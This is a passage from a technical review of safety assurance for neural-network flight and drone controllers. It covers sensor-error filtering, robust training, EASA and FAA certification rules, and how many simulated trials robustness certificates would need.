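| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
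| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Reported average over degradation levels | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The average minimum separation rose from 250 to 375 metres. The improvement under degradation is far too large to be due to chance. At R = 0.5, for instance, near mid-air collisions fell from 31 to one.

Without degradation, the rate rose from 0.02 to 0.08 (two events to eight). If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in nine. But the increase may still be real, because the filter makes the policy react to dangers that don't exist, and the most cautious setting (R_max = 1) also did worse than no filter when the data were accurate. A safeguard that is always active may therefore add risk on most flights to reduce it on a few. Activating it only when a monitor detects poor navigation data would avoid some of that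 risk but bring back the detection delay.

R_max has the same role as τ + η. With R_max at 0.1, observation filtering allowed for too little error and gave little protection once R reached 0.25. A designer would need navigation monitoring that rejects errors larger than R_max, or evidence that such errors don't occur.

Zongo and Wei think action filtering did poorly because it checks only one second ahead, while the policy has learned to resolve conflicts over many seconds. The effect of changing α supports this. Two drones 200 metres apart and closing at 20 metres a second score +10,000 with α at 5 seconds and −50,000 with α at 20. With α at 20, the filter intervened in encounters the policy would have resolved and did worse than no filter.

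One argument is that only action filtering offers a standalone guarantee, because its condition keeps the drones inside a safe set whatever the policy does, while observation filtering is only as safe as the policy's response. The argument is sound in principle, but the experiment shows how much it depends on its assumptions. Near mid-air collisions continued at the usual rate even though R_max was set to 1, which allows for every error tested, and the filter almost always found an acceptable command. One reason may be that the prediction assumes the other drone keeps its speed. The estimated state also isn't always the worst possible one. If two drones appear 10 metres apart on one axis, the formula moves them past each other until they are 74 metres apart on that axis, although the smallest possible gap is zero.

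### Training for bad data

A safeguard can also work with a policy trained to tolerate errors. Zongo and colleagues trained a policy on deliberately corrupted observations for the same kind of drone traffic. In their study, R is the probability that, at each step, the policy receives a corrupted state instead of the true one. R = 0.5 means a full-sized error half the time, so the results can't be compared with those of Zongo and Wei at the same R.

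The corruption comes from a formula,

corrupted state = S − κ × sign(∇V),

where V is the network's estimate of future reward and ∇V shows how V changes with each input. This moves every input by its full limit in the direction that lowers V, and avoids a slow search for a harmful error. It gives the exact minimum of V only if V is linear over the permitted range, which is a strong assumption for position errors of 60 metres. As written, the formula also selects the traffic picture that the network rates as worst, so it tends to exaggerate danger, whereas a spoofing attack may hide it.

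Training began with accurate data. A second stage added corrupted data and two penalties. The first penalized the policy for responding differently to true and corrupted states, and the second for departing from the original policy on accurate data. With only the first penalty, training became unstable and the drones had many near mid-air collisions even without corruption. The final policy kept near mid-air collisions close to zero up to R of about 0.35, compared with 0.25 for the original. At R = 0.95, the final policy had about 5 near mid-air collisions per episode and the original had about 18.

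The paper also proves a limit on the expected loss of reward,

γR / (1 − γ) × Q_max × √(2B),

where Q_max is the largest possible value of a command and B measures how much corruption changes the policy's choices. With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.35, the limit tells us something only if B is below about 0.0017, because otherwise it exceeds 2Q_max, the largest loss possible. It also concerns reward and gives no limit on the number of collisions.

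The model treats corruption at each step as independent of the other steps, so it doesn't cover a drag-off attack or any other persistent error. Zongo and colleagues expect their policy's advantage to shrink as an attack becomes more persistent.

### Certify the policy or the safeguard?

Advocates of certifying the safeguard argue that a simple monitor and backup are much easier to verify than a large network. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that the learned part may behave unexpectedly and relies on the architecture to keep this from affecting safety. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations* calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term path for advanced controllers, until engineers can prove enough about neural networks. ASTM also intends its run-time assurance pattern to let developers update the learned function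 with few changes to an existing approval.

Fenn and colleagues doubt that this is enough for the most critical functions. Under current processes, they argue, a level A safeguard would have to meet three conditions:

1. The learned function itself reaches at least level C.
2. The monitor detects every failure of that function under all operating conditions.
3. No failure of the function can disable the monitor.

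They think isolation could achieve the third, but are unsure whether the other two are feasible. The first has since become somewhat more plausible. Christensen and colleagues cite work that reached level C for selected applications, such as recognising runway signs, but this does not show that a learned flight controller could reach it. The second remains difficult because many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned, and so raise the same assurance problem.

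Certificates and run-time safeguards cover different sensor errors. No certificate for the policy can cover a 21-degree bias in its only angle-of-attack reading, so voting, comparison and a backup have to deal with it. For errors below the detection threshold, a closed-loop certificate shows that the policy stays safe without help. An uncertified policy might behave unsafely with a 1-degree bias that no monitor detects, and trigger the backup repeatedly. That is acceptable if the backup can fly the aircraft for as long as necessary. At cruising height, a simple law that lowers the nose is such a backup for a pitch controller. During landing, lowering the nose may itself cause an accident, so the case for certifying the policy as well is much stronger.

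## What do aviation rules require of a learned component?

An aviation authority approves the aircraft as a whole, and a neural network is one part of one of its systems. The rules therefore set how much evidence each part needs according to what would happen to the aircraft if that system failed.

### Severity, probability and single failures

Engineers list the ways a system could fail or misbehave, called failure conditions, and classify each by its worst effect. For large aeroplanes, EASA's rule is CS 25.1309, and its accompanying guidance assigns approximate probabilities to the classes. The last two columns of the table cover software.

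| Severity | Worst effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Assurance level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
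| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | None set | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | None | None set | E | 0 |

CS 25.1309 requires that any catastrophic failure condition "is extremely improbable" and "does not result from a single failure". Under the guidance, "extremely improbable" means a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The single-failure requirement applies however unlikely the failure is. Suppose the pitch controller has only one vane, and a bias in that vane can stall the aircraft near the ground. The design breaks the rule even if the vane's maker can prove that such a bias occurs less than once in a trillion hours.

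Three vanes with mid-value voting satisfy the rule only if the vanes fail independently. EASA's guidance treats several failures as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Water that freezes in two vanes at once, as on flight 888T, would probably count as a single failure.

### Why software has no failure rate

The probability targets suit parts that fail at random, such as vanes, wires and processors. A program doesn't wear out, and a mistake in it appears every time the triggering inputs arrive and only then. EASA explains in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) that safety assessments treat only hardware as failing at random and do not quantify the reliability of software. The calculation for a digital function usually includes only the reliability of its processor and inputs.

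Testing couldn't establish a failure rate for the most critical software. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 10⁹ hours, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion flight hours without a failure, which would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, a thousand years.

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software that both EASA and the FAA recognise, sets objectives for how developers write and check a program. Developers trace requirements to the code and back, test the code against the requirements, and measure how much of it the tests exercised. At level C the tests must run every statement. At level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program meets all 71 objectives, the authority accepts that its developers have looked hard enough for mistakes, but the program has no calculated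 failure rate.

### Why a trained network fits badly

The first problem is that engineers can't trace an individual weight in a neural network to a requirement, because the training program set it from data or simulated flights. In conventional software, an engineer can trace the line of code that holds the last good angle of attack for 1.2 seconds to the requirement behind it.

Coverage measurements are also much less useful for a neural network. The code that runs it is mainly loops that multiply and add, so a handful of test inputs can execute every statement yet reveal almost nothing about how the network responds to other readings. Full coverage can miss faults in conventional code too. Engineers could read the explicit rule in the A330's filter but still missed the timing that let a second spike through. However, an investigator could find that rule and rewrite it.

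Networks also make errors at a measurable rate. The outputs of the HCAS collision-avoidance networks differed from the table they were trained to approximate on 0.35% of entries. In conventional software, a known wrong output is a defect that the developers must correct or justify. Developers don't expect a large network to be right on every input, so its assessment has to include a failure probability, which software assessments had been able to leave out.

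A biased vane is a hardware failure, so under the single-failure rule engineers have to include its effect on the aircraft in the safety assessment. This is harder with a learned policy, because they have to test or analyse the network to establish its response, whereas they can work out the response of an explicit control law from its equations.

### Learning assurance

EASA's approach is learning assurance, which adapts development assurance to components that learn from data. The applicant must show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements and have "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". Generalisation means that the network performs well on data not used in its development.

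Traditional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and up again through tests. EASA draws learning assurance as a W because the network goes through this twice, first as a trained model and then as the version that runs on the aircraft's computer. In outline, the developers:

1. set requirements for the component, its operating conditions and the quality of its data;
2. collect and prepare separate data for training, validation and testing;
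3. choose the type of network, the training method and the acceptable levels of stability and robustness, then train the network;
4. verify the trained model on the test data;
5. convert the frozen model into software or hardware for the aircraft;
6. verify the converted version, called the inference model, and integrate it with the rest of the system, including the sensors;
7. confirm that the data and the tests covered everything they were supposed to cover.

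The second half of the W is necessary because conversion can change a network's behaviour, for example by storing its numbers with fewer digits.

All of this depends on the operational design domain (ODD), which EASA defines as the conditions in which the learned component is meant to work, including the range and distribution of each parameter. The ODD also records how parameters depend on each other. For the pitch controller, it might include angles of attack from −5 to 14 degrees and a range of airspeeds, with a narrower range of angles at high speed. It can also include sensor properties, such as the blur that vibration causes in a camera image.

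### The generalisation objective

Objective LM-04 asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", meaning a limit on how much worse the network may do in service than it did in development. EASA gives an example from statistical learning theory. With probability at least 1 − p, the gap between the two error rates is less than

√[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/p)) / N],

where N is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a set of functions the network could represent.

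For example, with d = 1,000, N = 1,000,000 and p = 0.001, the bound is 0.087, so a network that made no errors in training could still be wrong on 8.7% of inputs in service. Reducing the bound to 10⁻⁵ would take about 270 trillion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks unless the training set is unreasonably large, and suggests bounds from a large separate test set instead.

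A test set can support a much stronger claim. About 300,000 independent simulated flight hours without a failure, or 36 million of the 30-second example flights, would support a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁵ per hour with 95% confidence, which is the target for a major failure condition. A fast simulator might be able to run that many flights.

EASA notes that both kinds of bound concern averages. If a certain vane fault occurs once in a million hours, a controller that mishandles it every time can still meet a target of 10⁻⁵. That may be acceptable if the effect is major, but not if it is catastrophic, because the single-failure rule applies however rare the fault is. An average error rate therefore can't replace evidence about specific sensor faults.

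### The stability and robustness objectives

EASA separates stability, which concerns small changes, from robustness, which concerns performance in all foreseeable conditions. These are the objectives that bear on them:

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Conditions or examples EASA gives |
|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | Set metrics and acceptable levels for robustness and stability | Perturbations that represent the ODD |
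| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | Replaced, noisy or mislabelled training data |
| LM-12 | Verify the stability of the trained model, "covering the whole AI/ML constituent ODD" | Sensor noise, in ordinary cases and at edge and corner cases |
| LM-13 | Verify the robustness of the trained model "in adverse conditions" | Snow or fog for a camera, data unlike the training data, adversarial inputs |
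| IMP-09 | Verify the stability of the inference model | As for LM-12 |
| IMP-10 | Verify the robustness of the inference model in adverse conditions | As for LM-13, but with no mention of adversarial inputs |
| LM-16 | Confirm that verification of the trained model is complete | Stability checks that cover the whole ODD |

LM-11 is about training. If a few changed data points or a different random start produce a very different network, the process isn't repeatable. LM-12 is about the finished network, and EASA gives a formal definition. For chosen limits a and b, a model f is stable if

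‖x′ − x‖ < a implies ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < b.

Suppose the pitch controller moves the elevator by 2 degrees for each degree of change in its reading. If a = 0.25 degrees, the controller meets the definition with b = 0.5 degrees throughout the ODD. A controller that picks commands from a list can't meet the definition near a switching point unless b is at least as large as the jump between commands. Its designer would have to accept that jump and explain why it is harmless.

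EASA leaves the applicant to propose values for a and b. It says only that acceptable levels generally depend on the use and that the perturbations should represent the operational design domain (ODD). The definition compares two inputs to the network and their outputs, so it does not cover what the aircraft does afterwards.

For LM-13, EASA expects test cases and describes formal methods as promising but apparently limited, for now, to local evaluations. One suggested use is to search for inputs that make the network behave incorrectly and retrain it on them. How much a robustness certificate would count towards these objectives depends on what it covers.

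### What this means for a faulty sensor

Issue 02 lists sensor failures among the reasons a component may receive data outside its ODD. EASA expects the applicant to use some combination of three measures: a monitor that detects such data, functions that let the component keep delivering its intended behaviour, and functions that keep the whole system safe. It notes that monitoring can be fairly simple for a few numerical inputs and much harder for images.

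For the pitch controller, a monitor would catch the Lion Air bias at once, because the readings would be far above the ODD's upper limit of 14 degrees. A monitor that checks only the range of each input would miss a vane that freezes at 4 degrees, or a 5-degree bias when the true angle is 9 degrees, because the readings would stay within the allowed range.

EASA uses the term "inlier" for a wrong value that lies inside the operational design domain, such as a temperature recorded in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. But its definition covers data-handling errors during development, not a vane that gives wrong readings in flight.

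An applicant could close much of this gap by writing the dependencies between parameters into the ODD. A reading of 4 degrees that doesn't fit the pitch attitude and climb angle would then be outside the ODD, even though each value is normal by itself. The ODD monitor would be checking dynamic consistency, as the check in ASTM's standard does, and would have the same weakness in gusts.

Faults that remain inside the ODD fall under stability or robustness, and the wording is open to interpretation. An applicant could set *a* to 0.25 degrees, the accuracy of a healthy vane, and verify stability over the whole ODD without showing anything about a 5-degree bias. On a stricter reading that isn't enough, because robustness covers "all foreseeable conditions" and a stuck vane is certainly foreseeable. EASA's discussion of the operational domain cites a definition of that phrase that includes non-normal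 and emergency conditions.

The stricter reading is more convincing, partly because CS 25.1309 already requires the safety assessment to cover a biased or frozen vane and its effect on the aircraft, regardless of the learning objectives. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask whether an applicant's evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions".

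EASA says that if a design relies on two learned items being independent, as with redundant networks, the applicant should check that their errors are uncorrelated. Two networks trained on the same simulated flights could easily respond to a frozen vane in the same wrong way.

### Which components EASA will consider

Issue 02 is not binding, but it states what EASA will initially accept:

- **Assurance level.** No item in a learned component may need level A or B. For unsupervised learning, where the data have no correct answers attached, the limit is level D.
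- **Type of learning.** The guidance covers supervised and unsupervised learning but not reinforcement learning.
- **Learning in service.** The network must be frozen at approval.
- **Authority.** The guidance covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which may act automatically while a person oversees them and can override them. It does not cover Level 3, where human intervention is limited or absent.

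A pitch controller trained by reinforcement learning falls outside these limits. If its failure near the ground could destroy the aircraft, it would also normally need level A. EASA attributes the criticality limit to limited operational experience with the guidance and a lack of methods for showing compliance with some of the hardest objectives.

Aviation standards allow some functions to share assurance requirements, so a design with a level A monitor might in principle need only level C for the policy. Fenn and colleagues thought level C was the lowest level possible for a learned function behind a level A safeguard, and it is the highest that EASA will initially consider. However, EASA forbids reducing the level of items inside a learned component, so an applicant would have to agree with EASA that the architecture justified level C for the component as a whole.

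EASA only partly excludes reinforcement learning, because the safety assessment part of Issue 02, including the measures for data outside the ODD, applies to every type of learning. The objectives on data and training don't fit it, because a reinforcement learner has no fixed set of labelled examples. Its experience comes from a simulator and depends on the commands it tries.

One possible workaround is to train a second network to copy the first policy's commands, which is supervised learning. EASA suggests something similar for unsupervised models. The collision-avoidance networks that imitate tables are also supervised, and EASA allows networks that approximate another model to be tested entirely on data from a high-fidelity model. But an accurate copy would reproduce any unsafe commands, so the applicant would also need to show that the original commands were safe.

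### Where the rules stand

EASA published its first formal proposal on AI in aviation, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes it as a generic framework that covers AI Levels 1 and 2, and both supervised and unsupervised learning. A second proposal will apply the framework to the rules for each part of aviation.

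Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes EASA as saying that the proposal initially limits how critical AI systems can be and prevents continuous learning in safety-related ones. Developers may still improve a network offline and introduce the new version through a documented change. The article does not give the highest assurance level allowed.

In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues for tighter limits. It says that people must remain the only decision-makers and that systems whose processing nobody can follow are unsuitable on board. It also warns against rules that could give AI even limited authority in safety-critical settings. A learned pitch controller that corrects the elevator 20 times a second would be hard to reconcile with that position, even if the pilot could disconnect it at any moment.

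In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported on 10 September that comments on the NPA had closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

The technical guidance is changing faster. On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems built on logic and explicit knowledge) and Level 3 applications. If adopted, it would extend the guidance for the first time to the kind of learned controller studied in most of the robustness literature.

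EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment, and the engineering society SAE are jointly writing the more detailed industry standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. In October 2026, the responsible working group's page, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate document on reinforcement learning, including an analysis of what the standard does not cover, has a target date of 30 June 2027.

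### The FAA's approach

The FAA starts from almost the same safety rule. It revised its own section 25.1309 in 2024 and wrote the ban on catastrophic single failures into the text. But on machine learning, the FAA has published a *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) that sets out principles and planned work, with no counterpart to objectives such as LM-12 and LM-13.

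The roadmap distinguishes *learned* AI, which is fixed before use, from *learning* AI, which changes in service. It favours introducing AI gradually, beginning where the risk is low, and relies on existing aviation processes and industry standards. It advises against treating AI as a person, whereas EASA builds part of its framework around teamwork between people and AI.

In practice, EASA and the FAA may ask for similar evidence. Both can set conditions for individual projects while general rules are missing, and both have an interest in the joint standard. But European applicants already have a list of objectives, while American applicants must settle more of them with the FAA case by case.

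### Has any learned component been approved?

The clearest candidate for approval is a system that detects other aircraft. According to a background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager expected that an AI-based traffic detection system might be approved early in 2026. The note is second-hand, does not establish that the approval followed, and gives no assurance level. Detecting traffic is also a very different task from moving an aircraft's elevator.

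Issue 02 contains worked examples closer to control, including visual landing guidance developed with Daedalean and automatic taxiing developed with Boeing. EASA presents them as demonstrations in which developers applied parts of the guidance, not as approvals. The level C work on recognising runway signs that Christensen and colleagues cite also concerns perception. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA still described AI assistance to aircrew as something industry was exploring.

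A training manager quoted by Halldale says EASA expects no approvals of Level 2 or Level 3A systems before 2035, and none of fully unsupervised Level 3B systems until 2050. EASA's own statements in the article do not include these dates. If they are right, a learned controller that acts on its own commands is unlikely to receive EASA approval for about another decade, even with a pilot watching it.

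## Could a robustness certificate count as evidence for approval?

EASA asks applicants to verify that a trained network is stable and robust but lets them choose the method. A robustness certificate could supply part of that evidence, because it gives the size of the sensor error the controller tolerates. The certificate would have to cover the controller that actually flies, across the whole operational design domain (ODD). The authority would also have to trust the simulator and the verification software, and the failure probability would have to be low enough for the severity of the failure.

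### The controller that flies

A smoothing certificate covers only the smoothed policy, so the aircraft's computer has to add the noise in flight.

Engineers usually test a program by comparing its output with the expected output for the same input. With random noise, the pitch controller might command nose up the first time it receives a reading of 10.9 degrees in a test and hold the second time, and both commands could be correct. If the computer generates its noise from a stored starting number, called a seed, the same seed and readings always produce the same commands, so engineers can rerun a test exactly or reconstruct a flight after an incident.

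Each flight needs a new random seed because the whole-flight certificate gives a probability over all the noise the computer might draw. If a fleet reused one noise sequence, a fault that defeated that sequence would defeat it on every aircraft flying in the same conditions.

The single-decision certificate also has a chance α of being wrong at each reading, and an hour of flight has 72,000 readings. Keeping the chance of any wrong certificate in that hour below 10⁻⁹ requires an α of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. This lowers the largest radius that 1,000 samples can certify from 1.23 to 0.93 degrees, which is tolerable.

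Execution time may be a bigger obstacle. In *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024) propose that applicants document how long a learned controller takes to respond to a new state. The pitch controller receives a reading every 50 milliseconds. If one run of its network takes 20 microseconds, about what the collision-avoidance networks needed on a workstation, a vote over 1,000 copies takes 20 milliseconds. A flight computer that took two and a half times as long would spend all 50 milliseconds on the vote. Policy Smoothing needs only one run per reading, but its commands are more erratic because no vote evens them out.

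A deterministic proof about the base policy avoids these problems, provided it covers the inference model that runs on the aircraft and not just the network as trained.

### The whole operational design domain

LM-12 requires stability across the whole operational design domain (ODD), but a certified radius holds only around a single reading. *MLEAP Final report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues) concludes that current methods mostly verify local properties like this, except for some networks with few inputs.

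The pitch controller with one input is such an exception. Its ODD runs from −5 to 14 degrees, so a verification tool can cover it by checking 38 ranges of half a degree. With six inputs, each divided into 38 ranges, there are about 3 billion combinations to check. At a millisecond each, this would take one processor about 35 days. With eight inputs, it would take about 140 years.

Readings close to a switching point can't be certified. With two switching points and a sensor error of up to 0.25 degrees, these readings cover 1 degree of the 19-degree range, and the applicant would have to show that both commands are acceptable there.

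Whole-flight certificates have a different weakness, because they start from an average over many simulated flights. Even with a success rate of 99.9%, one flight in ten could end in a stall under conditions that occur in 1% of flights. An applicant can reduce this risk by certifying difficult conditions separately.

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues did something similar with ordinary tests in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025). Their simulated delivery vehicle had to reach its goal on at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In 500 trials from random starting positions, it succeeded 60.8% of the time and averaged 15.5 steps in the zones. In 250 trials that began close to an obstacle, it succeeded 57.6% of the time and averaged 23.5 steps, so the researchers judged that it failed both requirements there.

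The success rates are too close to 60% to be conclusive. A rate of 60.8% over 500 trials shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is above about 57%. The time in unsafe zones is more informative, but with an average of 15.5 steps, many individual missions could still exceed 20.

### The simulator

Most of the evidence for a learned controller comes from simulated flights. Imrie and colleagues require a simulator to reproduce the real dynamics accurately and to cover the operating environment, but in their example they assume that it does both perfectly.

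That assumption is hard to defend when the claimed failure rate is very low. Suppose one real flight hour in a million includes something the simulator leaves out, such as ice that changes how the wing stalls. Even if the controller never fails in billions of simulated hours, the simulations can't rule out a real failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. To support a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the applicant would need evidence that such omissions cause failures less than once in a billion hours, and more simulated flights can't provide it.

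A closed-loop proof similarly depends on its equations for the aircraft. If those equations include error limits, engineers can at least compare the limits with flight-test data.

Brat's slides, *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, describe a useful check developed at NASA for estimating how much images can differ from the training data before a network's performance falls off. The researchers built test sets that differ from the training data by increasing amounts, because engineers would be overconfident if they assumed that images in service resemble the training images. The slides also identify a need for ways to represent faults in machine learning, which NASA had not yet worked on.

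### The verification tool

If a faulty verification tool reports a proof that doesn't exist, later steps may never reveal the mistake. DO-178C therefore requires developers to qualify a tool if they rely on its output without checking it. A tool that could fail to detect an error needs the lowest of five qualification levels, TQL-5. If developers also use its result to justify skipping other kinds of verification, the tool needs the stricter TQL-4 for software at level A or B.

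DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, requires a formal analysis to be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when the property might be false. Applicants must also justify every assumption. Interval arithmetic and linear bounds meet the soundness requirement in principle, because their approximations can only leave a true property unproved. A smoothing certificate's guarantee has a small chance of being false, so an authority would probably treat it as a statistical test rather than a formal method.

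Rounding can invalidate a proof even when the method behind it is sound. Proofs usually treat weights and readings as exact numbers, but a computer stores a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. A proof that relies on a very small margin could therefore be wrong about the network on the aircraft. The verification tool can guard against this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, and by allowing for rounding in the flight computer.

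If a large, complicated solver outputs a proof that a small separate program can check, developers may be able to qualify the small program instead of the solver. Galibert and colleagues report that most formal tools for neural networks are still academic, though a few industrial ones are beginning to appear.

### How many trials would be enough?

If each simulated flight hour is a trial, then after n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n per flight hour with 95% confidence. Showing that a catastrophic failure condition occurs at a rate below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would therefore take about 3 × 10⁹ trials without a failure. These would take about four months on 1,000 processors, each simulating flight 1,000 times faster than real time.

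A robustness certificate needs many more. To guarantee a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ under any sensor error with a total size of up to σ, Policy Smoothing requires the failure rate with no sensor error to be at most

1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − 10⁻⁹) + 1) = 1 − Φ(7.0) = 1.3 × 10⁻¹².

Showing this takes about 2.3 × 10¹² trials, or 260 years on the same computers. Even then, with σ at 0.5 degrees, the guarantee would cover a constant bias of only up to 0.002 degrees over a full hour.

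At this level, the choice of random number generator matters. The Box–Muller method, a common way of producing Gaussian noise, can't produce a value beyond 6.66σ if it starts from 32-bit random numbers. A controller that failed only when the noise on one sensor reading exceeded 6.66σ would therefore pass every trial. A sensor error of σ on that reading would cause a failure whenever the noise exceeded 5.66σ, which has a probability of 7.6 × 10⁻⁹, almost eight times the target.

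The requirement is much lighter if the sensor error is itself rare. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and ends with the flight an hour later. The controller can then fail in one out of every 10,000 such flights and still meet the target, since 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹. A certificate for errors up to σ then takes about 2.5 million trials. (If engineers simulated one particular fault directly, about 30,000 trials would do, but they would learn nothing about other errors of the same size.)

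| Severity | Target per hour | Trials with no sensor error | Trials to cover errors up to σ | The same, if the fault occurs at 10⁻⁵ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹² | 2.5 million |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 11 billion | 6,800 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 43 million | None |

A major failure condition needs no trials in the last column because the fault is rare enough that the controller could fail every time it occurs and still meet the requirement.

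These lower numbers apply only to flights with the fault. The controller also has to fly safely with healthy sensors, and showing that alone still takes 3 × 10⁹ trials for a catastrophic failure condition. The calculation also depends on how soon someone notices the fault. The vane on Lion Air 610 had already given wrong readings on the previous flight. If a fault remains for 10 flight hours, the aircraft spends ten times as many hours with it, and the 2.5 million trials become about 43 million.

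### Does a rare fault excuse the controller?

The single-failure rule removes this relief for many catastrophic failure conditions, because it applies however rare the fault is.

The vane would be the only thing that had failed even if its fault caused a stall in only one flight in 10,000, when it coincided with a strong gust or an unlucky draw of smoothing noise. A gust that the aircraft should be able to handle is not a failure, and neither is noise that the controller adds on purpose. An authority would therefore have good reason to reject an applicant's argument that the fault isn't the only cause of the stall.

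The relief still applies to hazardous and major failure conditions, because the rule covers only catastrophic ones. It can also apply to a catastrophic condition if the error reaches the controller only after two independent failures. In the earlier example of three independent vanes, two fail together on about three flights in 100 million. For one-hour flights, the controller could then be allowed to fail in one of every 30 such cases, and certifying errors up to σ would take about 1,300 trials. However, two failed vanes could easily produce an error far larger than σ. The relief also would not apply if a single cause, such as freezing water, could disable both vanes.

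Under EASA's current limits, certification would take fewer trials than the catastrophic row suggests. Issue 02 allows learned components only up to assurance level C, which normally corresponds to major failure conditions. Certifying errors up to σ at the target for major failures takes 43 million trials, even without assuming the fault is rare. The 1,000 processors could run them in less than two days.

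### What the MLEAP project found

EASA managed MLEAP, a two-year research project on how applicants could meet the agency's learning-assurance objectives. According to EASA (2024), the partners were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE, and Numalis, and their results will support EASA's rulemaking and the working group on the joint industry standard.

Galibert and colleagues sort the methods into three kinds. Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely partly on expert judgment and give limited confidence. Statistical methods suit the stability of a trained network but not reachability analysis, which needs stronger guarantees. Formal methods suit both, but they scale poorly to large networks and usually cover only part of the input space. The researchers recommend combining methods.

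Smoothing is hard to place in this scheme because it relies on sampling, but its guarantee covers the worst error of a given size. Policy Smoothing extends the guarantee to the closed loop. An applicant could reasonably argue that smoothing deserves more credit than an ordinary statistical test, although the guarantee holds only for the simulated aircraft.

The ratings also warrant some caution because they are an initial assessment and because Numalis, which sells software for formal analysis, presented the robustness work at EASA's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day Conference* (2024). The project's three aviation examples were transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions with the ACAS Xu system. None controls an elevator many times a second, so the project provides little direct evidence about flight control.

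### A statistical certificate set by the regulator

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to publish an acceptable failure probability δ and a range of input errors ε. The developer would then use a statistical tool to show that the network's failure probability within that range is no higher than δ.

Aviation already has values for δ, so the proposal may be more useful for fixing ε, the size of input change a network should tolerate. EASA lets applicants propose that size themselves. A published value could stop an applicant from choosing 0.25 degrees simply because the network passes at that size.

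The proposed tool, RoMA, adds random errors to an input and records the highest score that the network gives to a wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, RoMA uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score above a chosen threshold. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs. Neither tool needs access to the network's weights, so a regulator could repeat the test after every update.

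RoMA can return a tiny probability from a small sample because it extends a fitted curve, but this extrapolation is also its main weakness. If a network fails on one random error in a million, 1,000 samples will almost certainly include no failures, and the scores may still look normally distributed. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee breaks down if the scores aren't normal. They report that in one test on a language model, the estimate was still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact answer. But 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, so the test doesn't show that RoMA works for probabilities that small.

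Levy and Perl propose 10⁻⁹ per operating hour for an automatic braking system and say that Hoeffding's inequality gives the required sample size, but they do not work it out. Estimating an average to within t, with a chance α of being wrong, takes

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

samples. For t = 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, n is 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images a second, the test would take 73,000 years. The exact binomial calculation needs only 4.6 billion trials if none of them fails, so a different inequality would help enormously. The braking example is a description of the procedure and includes no test of a real system.

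The limit is per hour, but the tools estimate a probability per altered image. Converting one into the other requires knowing how many images the system processes in an hour and how many mistakes in a row would cause an accident.

The proposal has its own relief for rare faults. It multiplies the failure probability under each condition by how often that condition occurs, adds the results and compares the total with δ. In aviation, this sum would be open to the same objection under the single-failure rule. Testing with RoMA's random errors also provides no evidence about a vane that always reads 2 degrees low.

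### The case for formal proof

A closed-loop proof suits the single-failure rule better than any statistical certificate. If the proof shows that no bias below 6 degrees can cause a stall, it leaves no stall probability to multiply by the probability of the fault. The authority can then concentrate on whether the flight model is right and whether the bias could reach 6 degrees.

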